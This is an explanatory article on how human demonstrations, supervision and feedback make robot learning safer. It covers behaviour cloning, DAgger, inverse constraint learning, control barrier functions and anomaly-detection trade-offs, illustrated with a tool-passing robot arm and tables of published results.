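# Using human demonstration, supervision and feedback to make machine learning safer and to detect anomalies

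## Demonstration, supervision and feedback: the basic ideas

Machine learning systems that act on their surroundings, such as robots and driving software, can learn from people as well as from their own attempts. A person can show the system what to do (demonstration), watch it and step in (supervision), or judge what it has done (feedback). Engineers use this input to prevent harm while a system learns and after it goes into use. The input also provides records of normal operation, and software can compare new behaviour with those records and raise an alarm when they differ.

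A robot arm that learns to pass tools to a mechanic should offer a screwdriver or a knife handle first, but how it offers a claw hammer should depend on whether the mechanic wants to drive a nail or pull one. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) studied this task using a walking robot with an arm. Twelve people each received five objects, including a screwdriver and a hammer, with each of two methods, making 60 handovers per method. The method that matched the tool's position to the person's open hand produced 2.67 times as many handovers that needed no adjustment as the older method did. The robot worked from computer-generated pictures of hands holding tools rather than from trial and error. *RoboAssist* (2026) applies handovers to surgical assistance by a humanoid robot, where a badly presented blade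 can do more harm than an awkward grip.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, used as training data. An engineer might steer the arm by remote control to carry a tool from the rack to a waiting hand fifty times, handle first each time. Once the arm is trained on these recordings, its first attempts will already look something like a handover.

*Supervision* means that a person watches the arm act and can block an action or take control. An *intervention* is any act by the supervisor that changes what the arm does. If the arm starts to swing a knife round blade first, the supervisor can cancel that one movement, or take the controls and finish the handover. A *takeover* is a period during which the person controls the arm.

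*Feedback* is a person's judgement of behaviour or of an alarm, given as a rating, a comparison or a label. Scheidemann and colleagues had participants rate the robot from 1 to 5 on matters such as how well it understood the task. They also had reviewers, who did not know which method they were watching, sort videos of the handovers by how much the person had to adjust the tool before using it. Feedback on an alarm can be as simple as telling the system to ignore it because it was caused by a reflection on the wrench.

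### Why trial and error is dangerous

The *state* is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at a given moment, including the angles of the joints, the tool in the gripper and the position of the mechanic's hand. An *action* is something the arm does, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The arm's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, perhaps 1 for a tool the mechanic can use at once and −100 for cutting the mechanic. In *reinforcement learning*, the arm learns by trial and error. It tries actions, records the rewards and shifts its policy towards actions that scored well.

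A reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximise the return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a successful handover that earns a reward of 1 after ten steps is worth about 0.35 at the start.

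To discover which actions score well, the arm has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to take a random action on a small share of steps. If that share is one in ten and a handover takes 100 steps, the arm makes about ten random movements per handover, or about 5,000 over 500 practice handovers. Some of these happen with a blade near a hand. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of actions.

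A large penalty for cutting someone does not solve this, because the penalty arrives after the cut. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a robot that learns without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Even one try is too many for a *catastrophic action*, which is one that the supervisor deems unacceptable at any time, including early in training. A person can block such actions before they happen, but Gu and colleagues consider the human labour prohibitive in complex real-world applications. Researchers are therefore interested in a *blocker*, a classifier trained to imitate a person's decisions about which actions to block.

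Judging policies by their average return creates a separate problem, which would remain even if practice had no downsides. García and Fernández repeat an example with two policies whose expected returns are 311 and 310, leaving out a small term that both share. Standard reinforcement learning would select the first, but its worst outcome is 44, while the second's is still 310. Few people would accept that risk for one extra point of expected return. Optimising for the worst case can also cause problems. The survey reports an experiment near a simulated cliff in which a worst-case learner became extremely pessimistic.

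The usual remedy is a *constraint*, a limit that behaviour must respect however much reward breaking it would bring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons for using a constraint instead of another reward term: some breaches are very rare but enormously damaging, some are intolerable even while the system is still learning, and some cannot be expressed as a smooth numerical penalty. However, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that capping the expected harm per run, as much constrained learning does, does not guarantee that any individual run is safe.

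People were teaching machines by demonstration before safety became a concern. Software researchers were writing about "programming by example" and "programming by demonstration" in the mid-1980s, and early industrial robots replayed positions through which an operator had moved them. Replaying worked as long as every part on the line was the same. To handle varied parts, researchers began using the recordings as training data, and by 1988 a neural network had learned to steer a van from human driving. Reinforcement learning researchers also turned to human teachers. Clouse and Utgoff published work on teacher advice in 1992, and the winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 competition seeded its search with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) distinguishes between using a teacher's examples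 to start learning and deriving the whole policy from them. García and Fernández gathered such work under the name "safe reinforcement learning", and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) later surveyed its methods, theory and benchmarks.

### Harm during learning and harm in use

García and Fernández define their field as covering safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The two are separate because a system can be safe in one and not the other. A robot arm that practises only in simulation hurts nobody while it learns but may still injure a mechanic once deployed, while an arm that breaks its grippers during laboratory training may go on to work safely for years. Demonstrations and a supervisor with a stop button help a lot to prevent harm in the laboratory, but they help less in conditions that training did not cover.

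*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of robot arms that train in a controlled setting and then go to people's homes, which always differ from it. A vision system that has learned to recognise a pan partly by the kitchen behind it may fail on a pan left on a sofa. The tool-passing arm could encounter a gloved hand, an oily wrench or low winter sun.

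Testing before release provides limited evidence of safety. If a robot arm completes n independent handovers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Gao and colleagues calculate a bound of 5.8% after 50 trials without a failure. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 handovers without a failure, and the bound would apply only to the conditions covered by the trials.

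So the team has to watch for trouble while the arm is in use. It cannot simply train a classifier on failures, because it has few recordings of them and none of the kinds that nobody foresaw. But it has many normal runs, including the demonstrations and the runs that supervisors let pass, and *anomaly detection* starts from these. A detector learns what the normal runs have in common, scores each new moment or run by how far it departs from them, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm prevents harm only if a person or another system can respond in time.

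### Anomalies, unfamiliar inputs and failures

An *anomaly* is an input, event or behaviour that departs from what people have established as normal. An *out-of-distribution* input is unlike the data a model was trained on. A *task failure* is a run that does not achieve its purpose. People confuse the three because they often coincide, but each can occur without the others.

- **Out-of-distribution only.** The workshop buys screwdrivers with green handles and adds them to its list of approved tools. No training recording contains a green handle. The arm passes one correctly.
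- **Anomaly only.** Workshop rules require full lighting. One evening a lamp fails, and the arm passes a hammer correctly in the gloom, because some of its training recordings happened to come from a dim room.
- **Task failure only.** The mechanic wants to pull nails, and the arm presents the claw hammer for striking. Tool, light and motion all match the normal runs. The mechanic needs both hands to turn the hammer round, which Scheidemann and colleagues would grade as a failure.

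As in the dim-room case, real training data can come from outside the approved conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic training images for a system that finds runways during landing. Only 7,868, about 64%, fell within the range of approach positions and angles the system was intended for. They recommend separate monitors for breaches of the operating conditions, for inputs unlike the training data and for signs that the model itself is going wrong.

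The gap between unfamiliar inputs and errors can also be measured. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution images and counted how many of an image classifier's mistakes it would catch. With images of objects from entirely new classes, the median was below 93%, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images, which the detector correctly let through. With altered or deliberately manipulated images, the detector caught a smaller share. It also rejected images that the classifier had labelled correctly. One classifier was still right on 80% of images brightened by a factor of two, compared with 94% of the originals, but a perfect detector would reject all the brightened images. The percentages come from still photographs and do not carry over to a robot arm, but the reasoning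 does. Anyone who reports a detector's accuracy should say which of the three events they counted.

### False alarms, misses and rare failures

A *false alarm* is an alarm on a normal case, and the *false alarm rate*, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of normal cases that the detector flags. A *miss* is a real anomaly or failure that the detector does not flag, and the *miss rate* is the share of real anomalies or failures that it misses. If a supervisor responds to an alarm and prevents the failure, the run then looks normal, but Gao and colleagues note that this does not make the alarm false.

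A lower threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. Engineers can set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out normal cases to bound the false alarm rate under stated assumptions. Even with a low bound, most alarms can be false if failures are rare.

Suppose the arm makes 10,000 runs, of which 10 will fail. The detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%.

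- Of the 10 failures, it catches 9 and misses 1.
- Of the 9,990 normal runs, it flags 5%, or about 500.
- Of some 509 alarms in total, 9 are real. That is 1.8%, or one in 57.

In general, with p for the share of runs that fail, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

The detector in this example is still useful, since an alarm raises the chance of failure from 0.1% to 1.8% and the absence of one lowers it to about one in 9,500. But people have to review the alarms, and at two minutes each, 509 of them take 17 hours. If the *review budget*, the number of flagged cases that people have time to examine, is 100, a random selection of that many alarms will contain about two of the nine real failures. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms beside the nine real ones, but only if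 the miss rate stayed the same. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually increases the miss rate.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on how much the response disrupts the work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated for simulated robot tasks that if each alarm triggers a reset, even a detector that spots every failure immediately is worth using only if its false alarm rate is no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. Their model counts time and restarts but not injuries. Where the failure is a cut hand, a workshop might reasonably accept many more needless stops.

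Human time is the scarce resource in all of this, and each kind of contribution spends it differently.

| Human contribution | Protects against | Cost in human time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Dangerous random actions early in training | Recording every task and its variants in advance | Small errors compound until the arm reaches states that no recording covers |
| Supervision by blocking | Catastrophic actions during training | Constant watching, until a blocker can replace the person | The person reacts late, or the blocker lets an unfamiliar danger through |
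| Supervision by takeover | Runs that start to go wrong, in training or in use | Watching, plus the length of each takeover | The person gets control too late to recover |
| Feedback on behaviour | Policies that score well but that people judge unsafe | A short judgement, many times over | Raters disagree, or overlook a danger |
| Feedback on alarms | Repeated false alarms, and misses that a better detector would catch | Reviewing flagged runs, up to the review budget | False alarms use up the budget, and missed failures never reach a reviewer |

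## Giving the system a safe starting point with demonstrations

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, describe as supervised learning on expert demonstrations recorded in advance. For the tool-passing arm, it works as follows:

1. An operator steers the arm through fifty handovers. At each step, software stores what the sensors registered and the action the operator chose. With 100 steps per handover, this gives 5,000 pairs.
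2. Engineers set aside ten of the handovers for testing.
3. They train a neural network on the other forty, adjusting it until its output for each observation comes close to the operator's action.
4. They measure the network's error on the ten test handovers and, if it is low enough, let the network control the arm.

This procedure does not require random movements near a hand. García and Fernández describe experiments in simple grid worlds where a better-informed starting point drastically reduced the number of times the learner moved into an obstacle.

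A cloned policy copies the operator's actions but does not explicitly record what the operator was avoiding, so inferring constraints from demonstrations requires other methods.

### How small errors compound

The arm can fail often even when the error measured in step 4 is very low. The test recordings contain only states that the operator reached. Once the network controls the arm, each action affects the next observation, so a small mistake can take the arm into a state the operator never reached.

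Let e be the chance of a wrong action at each step, as long as the arm stays in states like those in the recordings, and let T be the number of steps. Suppose that after one slip every later action is wrong too. A slip at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps. Summing over every step at which the slip could happen, the expected number of bad steps is about

e[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of eT². If the arm instead gets back on course at the next step, each slip costs one bad step and the expected total is only eT.

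With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 bad steps compared with 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the figures to about 20 and 0.2. The average of 5 comes from the roughly 10% of handovers that go wrong for about half their length, while the other 90% have no slips.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established the quadratic growth. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the cost can grow linearly with T if training penalises the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the same policy is used at every time step, and that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without additional assumptions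 no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate, even if it can query the expert during training. Errors may grow even faster for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and velocities. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a physically stable system. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the team has also watched the policy control the system.

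### DAgger: labelling the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning and then repeats three steps:

1. Let the current policy control the system, and record the states it reaches.
2. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken.
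3. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.

If the arm drifts towards the mechanic's wrist in one round, the expert labels those moments with movements away from the wrist, and the next policy trains on those labels. After the last round, engineers keep the policy that did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of data. After 5 rounds the DAgger policy almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve as they added more laps.

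Their theorem puts the extra cost, compared with the expert, at no more than uTe′ plus a constant. Here e′ is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound has several conditions:

- The expert can label whatever states the learner reaches.
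- The training method is "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy.
- The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The bound is useful only if e′ is small, so some policy of the chosen type must be able to copy the expert's labels closely. The bound also depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could correct any mistake within a step or so, u is about 1 and the bound grows linearly with T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to the order of eT². Cutting someone's hand is that kind of mistake, so DAgger loses its mathematical advantage for the actions that matter most for safety.

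Collecting the data is also dangerous. In the first rounds an unfinished policy controls the system, and DAgger relies on it making mistakes for the expert to label. When the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track, but a real car that leaves the road may injure someone, and an expert who labels the recording afterwards cannot prevent that. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose the action on a random share of steps, which reduces early mistakes, but the policy may still be in control when the blade passes the hand. HG-DAgger, a later variant, lets the supervisor decide when to take over. Alternatively, a team can run the early rounds in simulation or with a blunt tool and a dummy hand.

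### What to demonstrate

Fifty smooth handovers by a skilled operator make a poor training set because they contain almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. Ross and colleagues saw this problem in a second game, *Super Mario Bros.* Their expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right against one, because no recording included that position.

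A team therefore needs recordings of recovery as well as of ordinary operation. The operator can start some runs in a bad state, such as with the arm too close to the wrist or the tool slipping, and record only the correction. The team can also add small random disturbances to the arm's movements while the operator steers, so that the operator has to keep correcting them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that this limits compounding error in the setting it studies. Adding disturbances is less hazardous than DAgger's early rounds because a person chooses every action and engineers choose the size of the disturbances.

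Rare conditions, such as thick gloves, an oily wrench or a failed lamp, need to be staged because a small set of ordinary recordings will probably miss them. If one mechanic in 200 wears thick gloves, fifty recordings have only a 22% chance of including gloves.

Recordings of failures can also be useful, although the policy should not copy them. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, recorded three sets for each task on a real robot arm: successful runs, recoveries from near-failures, and failures that an operator deliberately steered the robot into. They used the failures to train a model that predicts failure a few steps ahead. Recording all three sets took a person 30 to 60 minutes per task.

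Several signs in testing point to gaps in coverage. The failure rate may stop falling as more recordings of the same kind are added, as happened with the kart. Failures may cluster in one place or condition, or the robot may freeze where a person would back off and try again. The error on recorded data may also differ greatly from the failure rate when the policy is in control. To find gaps before the mechanic encounters them, testers should start some runs from displaced positions. They should also report results separately for each condition, because a policy could succeed in 98% of runs overall and still fail on every gloved hand.

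### How later reinforcement learning can undo a safe start

A cloned policy is rarely better than its teacher, so engineers often improve it with reinforcement learning, which is called *fine-tuning*. They can start from the cloned policy, keep the demonstrations and continue to train on them, or do both. García and Fernández warn that starting from a cloned policy does not by itself prevent harm, because the system later explores states that the demonstrations did not cover.

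Value estimates can cause a further problem. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the return that will follow each action in each state. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) uses a small example to show how these estimates can mislead, and the example can be adapted to the arm. Suppose the arm has learned to carry a knife round the mechanic's hand. No recording shows the route over the hand, so the estimates for states along it are arbitrary, and in this case they happen to be high. One exploratory movement in that direction is enough for the update rule to copy the high value back to the action that led there. The policy then favours the route over the hand until bad results, which on a real arm could be injuries, bring the estimate down.

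Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned policies on three simulated movement tasks with a widely used algorithm. On two of the tasks, every policy dropped to nearly random performance before recovering, even those that had started out good. More cautious algorithms largely avoided the drop but learned much more slowly. Policies trained only by behaviour cloning are particularly vulnerable to this drop because they come without value estimates. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) found that starting with random value estimates made the system forget a good policy.

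The usual protection is to penalise the new policy for moving away from the old one. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues removed such a penalty, and training made early progress but then collapsed. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists a warm-up period, in which the old policy gathers fresh data before any updates begin. This helps, but only partly. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), performance still dipped after a warm-up of 5,000 steps, though it recovered faster than with two other algorithms. Neither the penalty nor the warm-up prevents the policy from taking any particular action.

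Most of these studies measure performance, which can drop without causing any harm. Li and colleagues counted failures directly, such as a fragile object hitting a wall. When their model predicted trouble, a separate policy trained on the recovery recordings took control. This reduced failures during fine-tuning by 43.6% on average in simulation and by 73.1% on the real arm. Each task still had between about 880 and 3,400 runs that ended in such a failure during a million steps of simulated practice, which would be far too many near a person.

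### AutoSERL: guidance from a single demonstration

A person can make fine-tuning safer by watching and taking over when necessary, as in HIL-SERL, a method for training real robots, but this occupies a skilled operator throughout training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, a system designed to replace the operator's takeovers with automatic corrections. AutoSERL derives these corrections from one recorded demonstration, on which a person marks a safe retreat point and a point of stable contact with the target.

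During training, a window slides along the demonstrated path. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps between the two marked points, the planner moves it to the retreat point and replays that stretch of the demonstration. Once the robot completes a run with fewer than ten corrections, the corrections stop permanently.

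Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks using two robot arms. They compared it with HIL-SERL, SERL (the same kind of reinforcement learning without takeovers), behaviour cloning, and MILES, which learns to return to a single demonstration and follow it. SERL and HIL-SERL each started with 20 demonstrations, and behaviour cloning had 1 to 20, depending on the task. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test runs of each task with its corrections switched off.

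| Task | AutoSERL: minutes to 50/50 | HIL-SERL: minutes to 50/50 | SERL after AutoSERL's training time | Behaviour cloning | MILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 20/50 | 5/50 | 0/50 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0/50 | 2/50 | 33/50 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0/50 | 37/50 | 42/50 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6/50 | 38/50 | 1/50 |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 2/50 |
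| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0/50 | 35/50 | 0/50 |

This is good evidence that AutoSERL learns quickly with little human effort, although people still had to label which runs succeeded. It is not evidence of safety, because Liu and colleagues report no counts of collisions, damage or excessive force, though they write that their method is about as safe as systems that filter out hazardous actions. Both arms had force readings, so the researchers could have counted contacts above some limit. Success rates are not a substitute for such a count. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) studied simulated agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, and found that the usual measures of success and efficiency provide little information about collisions.

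Some of AutoSERL's results give reasons for caution. When Liu and colleagues removed the retreat-and-replay rule but kept the sliding window, the robot learned the insertion tasks less well than with plain SERL, because the window could guide it into near-failures. The final policy also departs from the demonstration. It finished the power plug task in 54 steps, compared with the person's 99. Training used a discount factor of 0.97, which makes success after 54 steps worth about four times as much as success after 99, and the reward includes nothing for avoiding obstacles. Nothing guarantees that the shorter path avoids them, although the person's path did.

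In *UniIntervene++*, a rival group (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AutoSERL on five tasks, including folding a towel and moving a ring. A person could take over during training, and did so for 14% of the steps with AutoSERL and 54% with HIL-SERL. After training, the success rate was 74% with AutoSERL and 84% with HIL-SERL. In one run the gripper missed the ring, and AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path, which it then followed without the ring. The single demonstration contained no second attempt at a grasp. Lin and colleagues did not count collisions either, so it is still unknown whether replacing the person with automatic corrections made training more or less dangerous.

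## Inferring safety limits from what experts avoid

If an operator always carries a knife around the mechanic's hand, even though the route over the hand is shorter, something on the shorter route may be off limits. If software could infer that limit, a robot could respect it in tasks that nobody has demonstrated. Researchers call this kind of inference *inverse constraint learning*. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) look for behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's and treat it as probably forbidden. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether making a sandwich or clearing the table. People easily forget to write such a rule down because a human helper would not need to be told.

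### A grid with two routes

Suppose a robot trolley has to go from S to G in this storeroom, where # marks shelves. Each step costs one point.

```
S A B C D E G
o # # # # # o
o o o o o o o
      F
```

The route along the top takes 6 steps and the route round the bottom takes 10. F is a dead-end bay. An expert who knows the storeroom goes round the bottom, which costs four extra points. If the expert never enters a forbidden cell and otherwise takes the shortest route, then:

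- S, G and the nine cells between them on the bottom route are safe, because the expert used them.
- At least one of A, B, C, D and E is forbidden. There are 31 combinations with at least one forbidden cell, and the demonstration fits all of them equally well.
- F could be either. The expert had no reason to go there.

Recording a second task helps, whereas recording the same trip again would not. Suppose the expert now goes from S to C and drives straight there through A and B. A, B and C must then be safe, so D, E or both are forbidden. That leaves 3 of the 31 combinations. A trip from G to E would show that E is also safe and leave only D. None of these trips provides information about F.

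Some demonstration tasks are more informative about a constraint than others. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

Several constraints can explain the same behaviour, which is known as the *identifiability* problem. Kim and colleagues proved that only one constraint fits if every expert is optimal and gives up some reward because of the constraint, and if there are as many distinct expert policies as pairs of states and actions. This grid, with 17 open cells and four moves, would need 68 policies. They consider finding the one true constraint too strong a goal for realistic problems, so they aim instead for a constraint that works well on average over tasks of the same kind. Even then, the number of tasks their proof requires grows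 with the square of the task length.

### Why infer a constraint instead of a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice. In the storeroom, a penalty of 5 points for entering D would explain the detour, which loses only 4. But suppose the trolley is then sent from C to E. The route through D takes 2 steps and the other way round takes 14. Avoiding D now loses 12 points, more than the penalty, so the trolley drives through it. A constraint against entering D would hold however long the detour was.

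In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) proposed learning one constraint shared by many tasks, such as a car's need to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Their method generates routes that would have outperformed the demonstrated ones, treats each as unsafe, and solves for a forbidden region consistent with both sets of routes.

A constraint that carries over to new tasks may not carry over to a different robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, which can be a larger set than the failures themselves. For example, a trolley moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. A competent expert never drives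 it towards a wall at that speed from less than 2 metres away, so the learned constraint rules out those states as well as the collision.

A trolley with brakes twice as strong needs only 1 metre to stop, so the old constraint would make it needlessly cautious. Constraints transfer better from a robot agile enough to avoid any obstacle at the last moment to a clumsier one. The agile robot's constraint marks only the obstacle, and the clumsier robot can learn in training how early to turn. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from robots that move differently and keeping only the states that are off limits for all of them.

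### Train, compare and tighten

Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a quantity f over a run of policy π. Let r be the known reward, let c be a function that gives high values to forbidden states and actions, and let π_E be the expert's policy. Starting from an initial guess at c, Kim and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. **Train.** Find the policy π that maximises J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) no higher than J(π_E, c).
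2. **Compare.** Collect the states that π visits and the expert does not.
3. **Tighten.** Choose the c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over all the policies trained so far. This raises c in places that attract the policy but not the expert.

For the first step, they train on the combined reward r − λc and increase the weight λ while the policy exceeds the limit.

Kim and colleagues proved that one of the constraints found this way yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. They also proved that the policy's violations of the true constraint exceed the expert's by at most a margin that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The proof assumes that the true constraint belongs to the class the method searches. The safety guarantee is relative to the expert, so it is weak if the expert is careless.

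The method tends to forbid too much when it learns from a single task. Training often rewards some randomness, so the policy has a small chance of reaching every state, including F. The easiest way to distinguish the policy from the expert is to forbid every state the expert did not visit. In the storeroom, this would forbid A to F, so a trolley sent to collect a part from C would have no permitted route.

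With several tasks, the method trains a separate policy for each reward but uses the same c for every task. It considers only constraints that the experts satisfy in every task, so the trip from S to C counts against forbidding A, B or C.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the method had to infer where the walls were. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and their demonstrations are much more consistent than those of a person using a joystick.

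### Control barrier functions

Software still has to keep the robot within a limit from moment to moment. A *control barrier function* B gives each state a number that is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In every state that the function covers, at least one available action must satisfy

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B can therefore fall quickly when the robot is well inside the set but cannot fall at all at the edge. A robot that starts inside the set and always obeys this rule stays inside.

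A *safety filter* applies the rule to another controller's actions. If an action breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that does not. Suppose the tool-passing arm must stay at least 10 cm from a stationary hand, B is the distance beyond that, and α(B) is 2B per second. At 30 cm from the hand, B is 20 cm and the arm may approach at up to 40 cm per second. At 15 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at 10 cm it is zero. If the controller commands an approach speed of 30 cm per second, the filter allows it when the arm is 30 cm from the hand but reduces it to 10 cm per second when the arm is 15 cm away.

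Engineers can calculate B when they know how the system moves and which states count as failures, although the calculation becomes very expensive for complex systems. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, deal with failures that are hard to define, such as driving too close behind another car. They start with safe demonstrations, a model of how the system moves, and a *reference controller* that does the task but ignores safety. Their method has four steps:

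1. Run the reference controller in simulation, correcting any action that would break the current learned limit.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the states in these runs from the expert's states.
3. Use the classifier as the new limit and repeat.
4. Once the limit has settled, label a fresh set of simulated runs as safe or unsafe and train a neural network on the labels to serve as B.

Yang and Sibai compared their method with ROCBF, which treats the edge of the region covered by the demonstrations as unsafe, and with a network trained on the true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, and then the percentage that reached the goal.

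| Simulated system | ROCBF | Yang and Sibai's method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Balancing pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car avoiding a square | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The results are close to those with true labels on the three simpler systems but much worse on the quadrotor, which has six state variables. Some of that gap comes from a shortcut that replaces the filter with a coarse search over actions until the last round. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and training took about 25% longer. A third method, iDBF, assumes that actions the expert was unlikely to take have unsafe results, and it crashed the quadrotor in 65.7% of runs.

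Two features would make the method harder to use outside a simulator. First, results depend heavily on the classifier score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for two of the systems, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum, and they recommend searching for a good value on validation data. However, a team that cannot define failure may also struggle to count failures during that search. Second, a neural network trained to act as a barrier function lacks the guarantee of a calculated one, because nothing ensures that it satisfies the rule in every state.

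### SafeQIL: lowering the value of unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not try to recover the constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, changes the estimates of future return that guide the policy. A classifier estimates the probability p that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. The step then counts for roughly

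p × (task reward) + (1 − p) × log p.

With a task reward of 1, a state with p = 0.9 is worth about 0.89 and one with p = 0.1 about −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the estimated return in an unfamiliar state from rising above that of the most similar demonstrated state. This addresses arbitrarily high estimates on routes that no recording covers. The robot can still learn to return from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one, because the later steps receive normal rewards.

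Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded a person controlling simulated robots by keyboard, with 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They compared SafeQIL with four other methods. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety, SAC-GAIL only imitates the demonstrations, and ICRL and VICRL infer constraints. The table shows the average safety cost per run, which rises as the robot breaks constraints, followed by the task reward.

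| Task | SAC | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SafeQIL | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among obstacles | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 44.8 / 7.2 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Circling within boundaries | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 34.0 / 11.9 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 98.2 / 0.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 0 / 14.1 |
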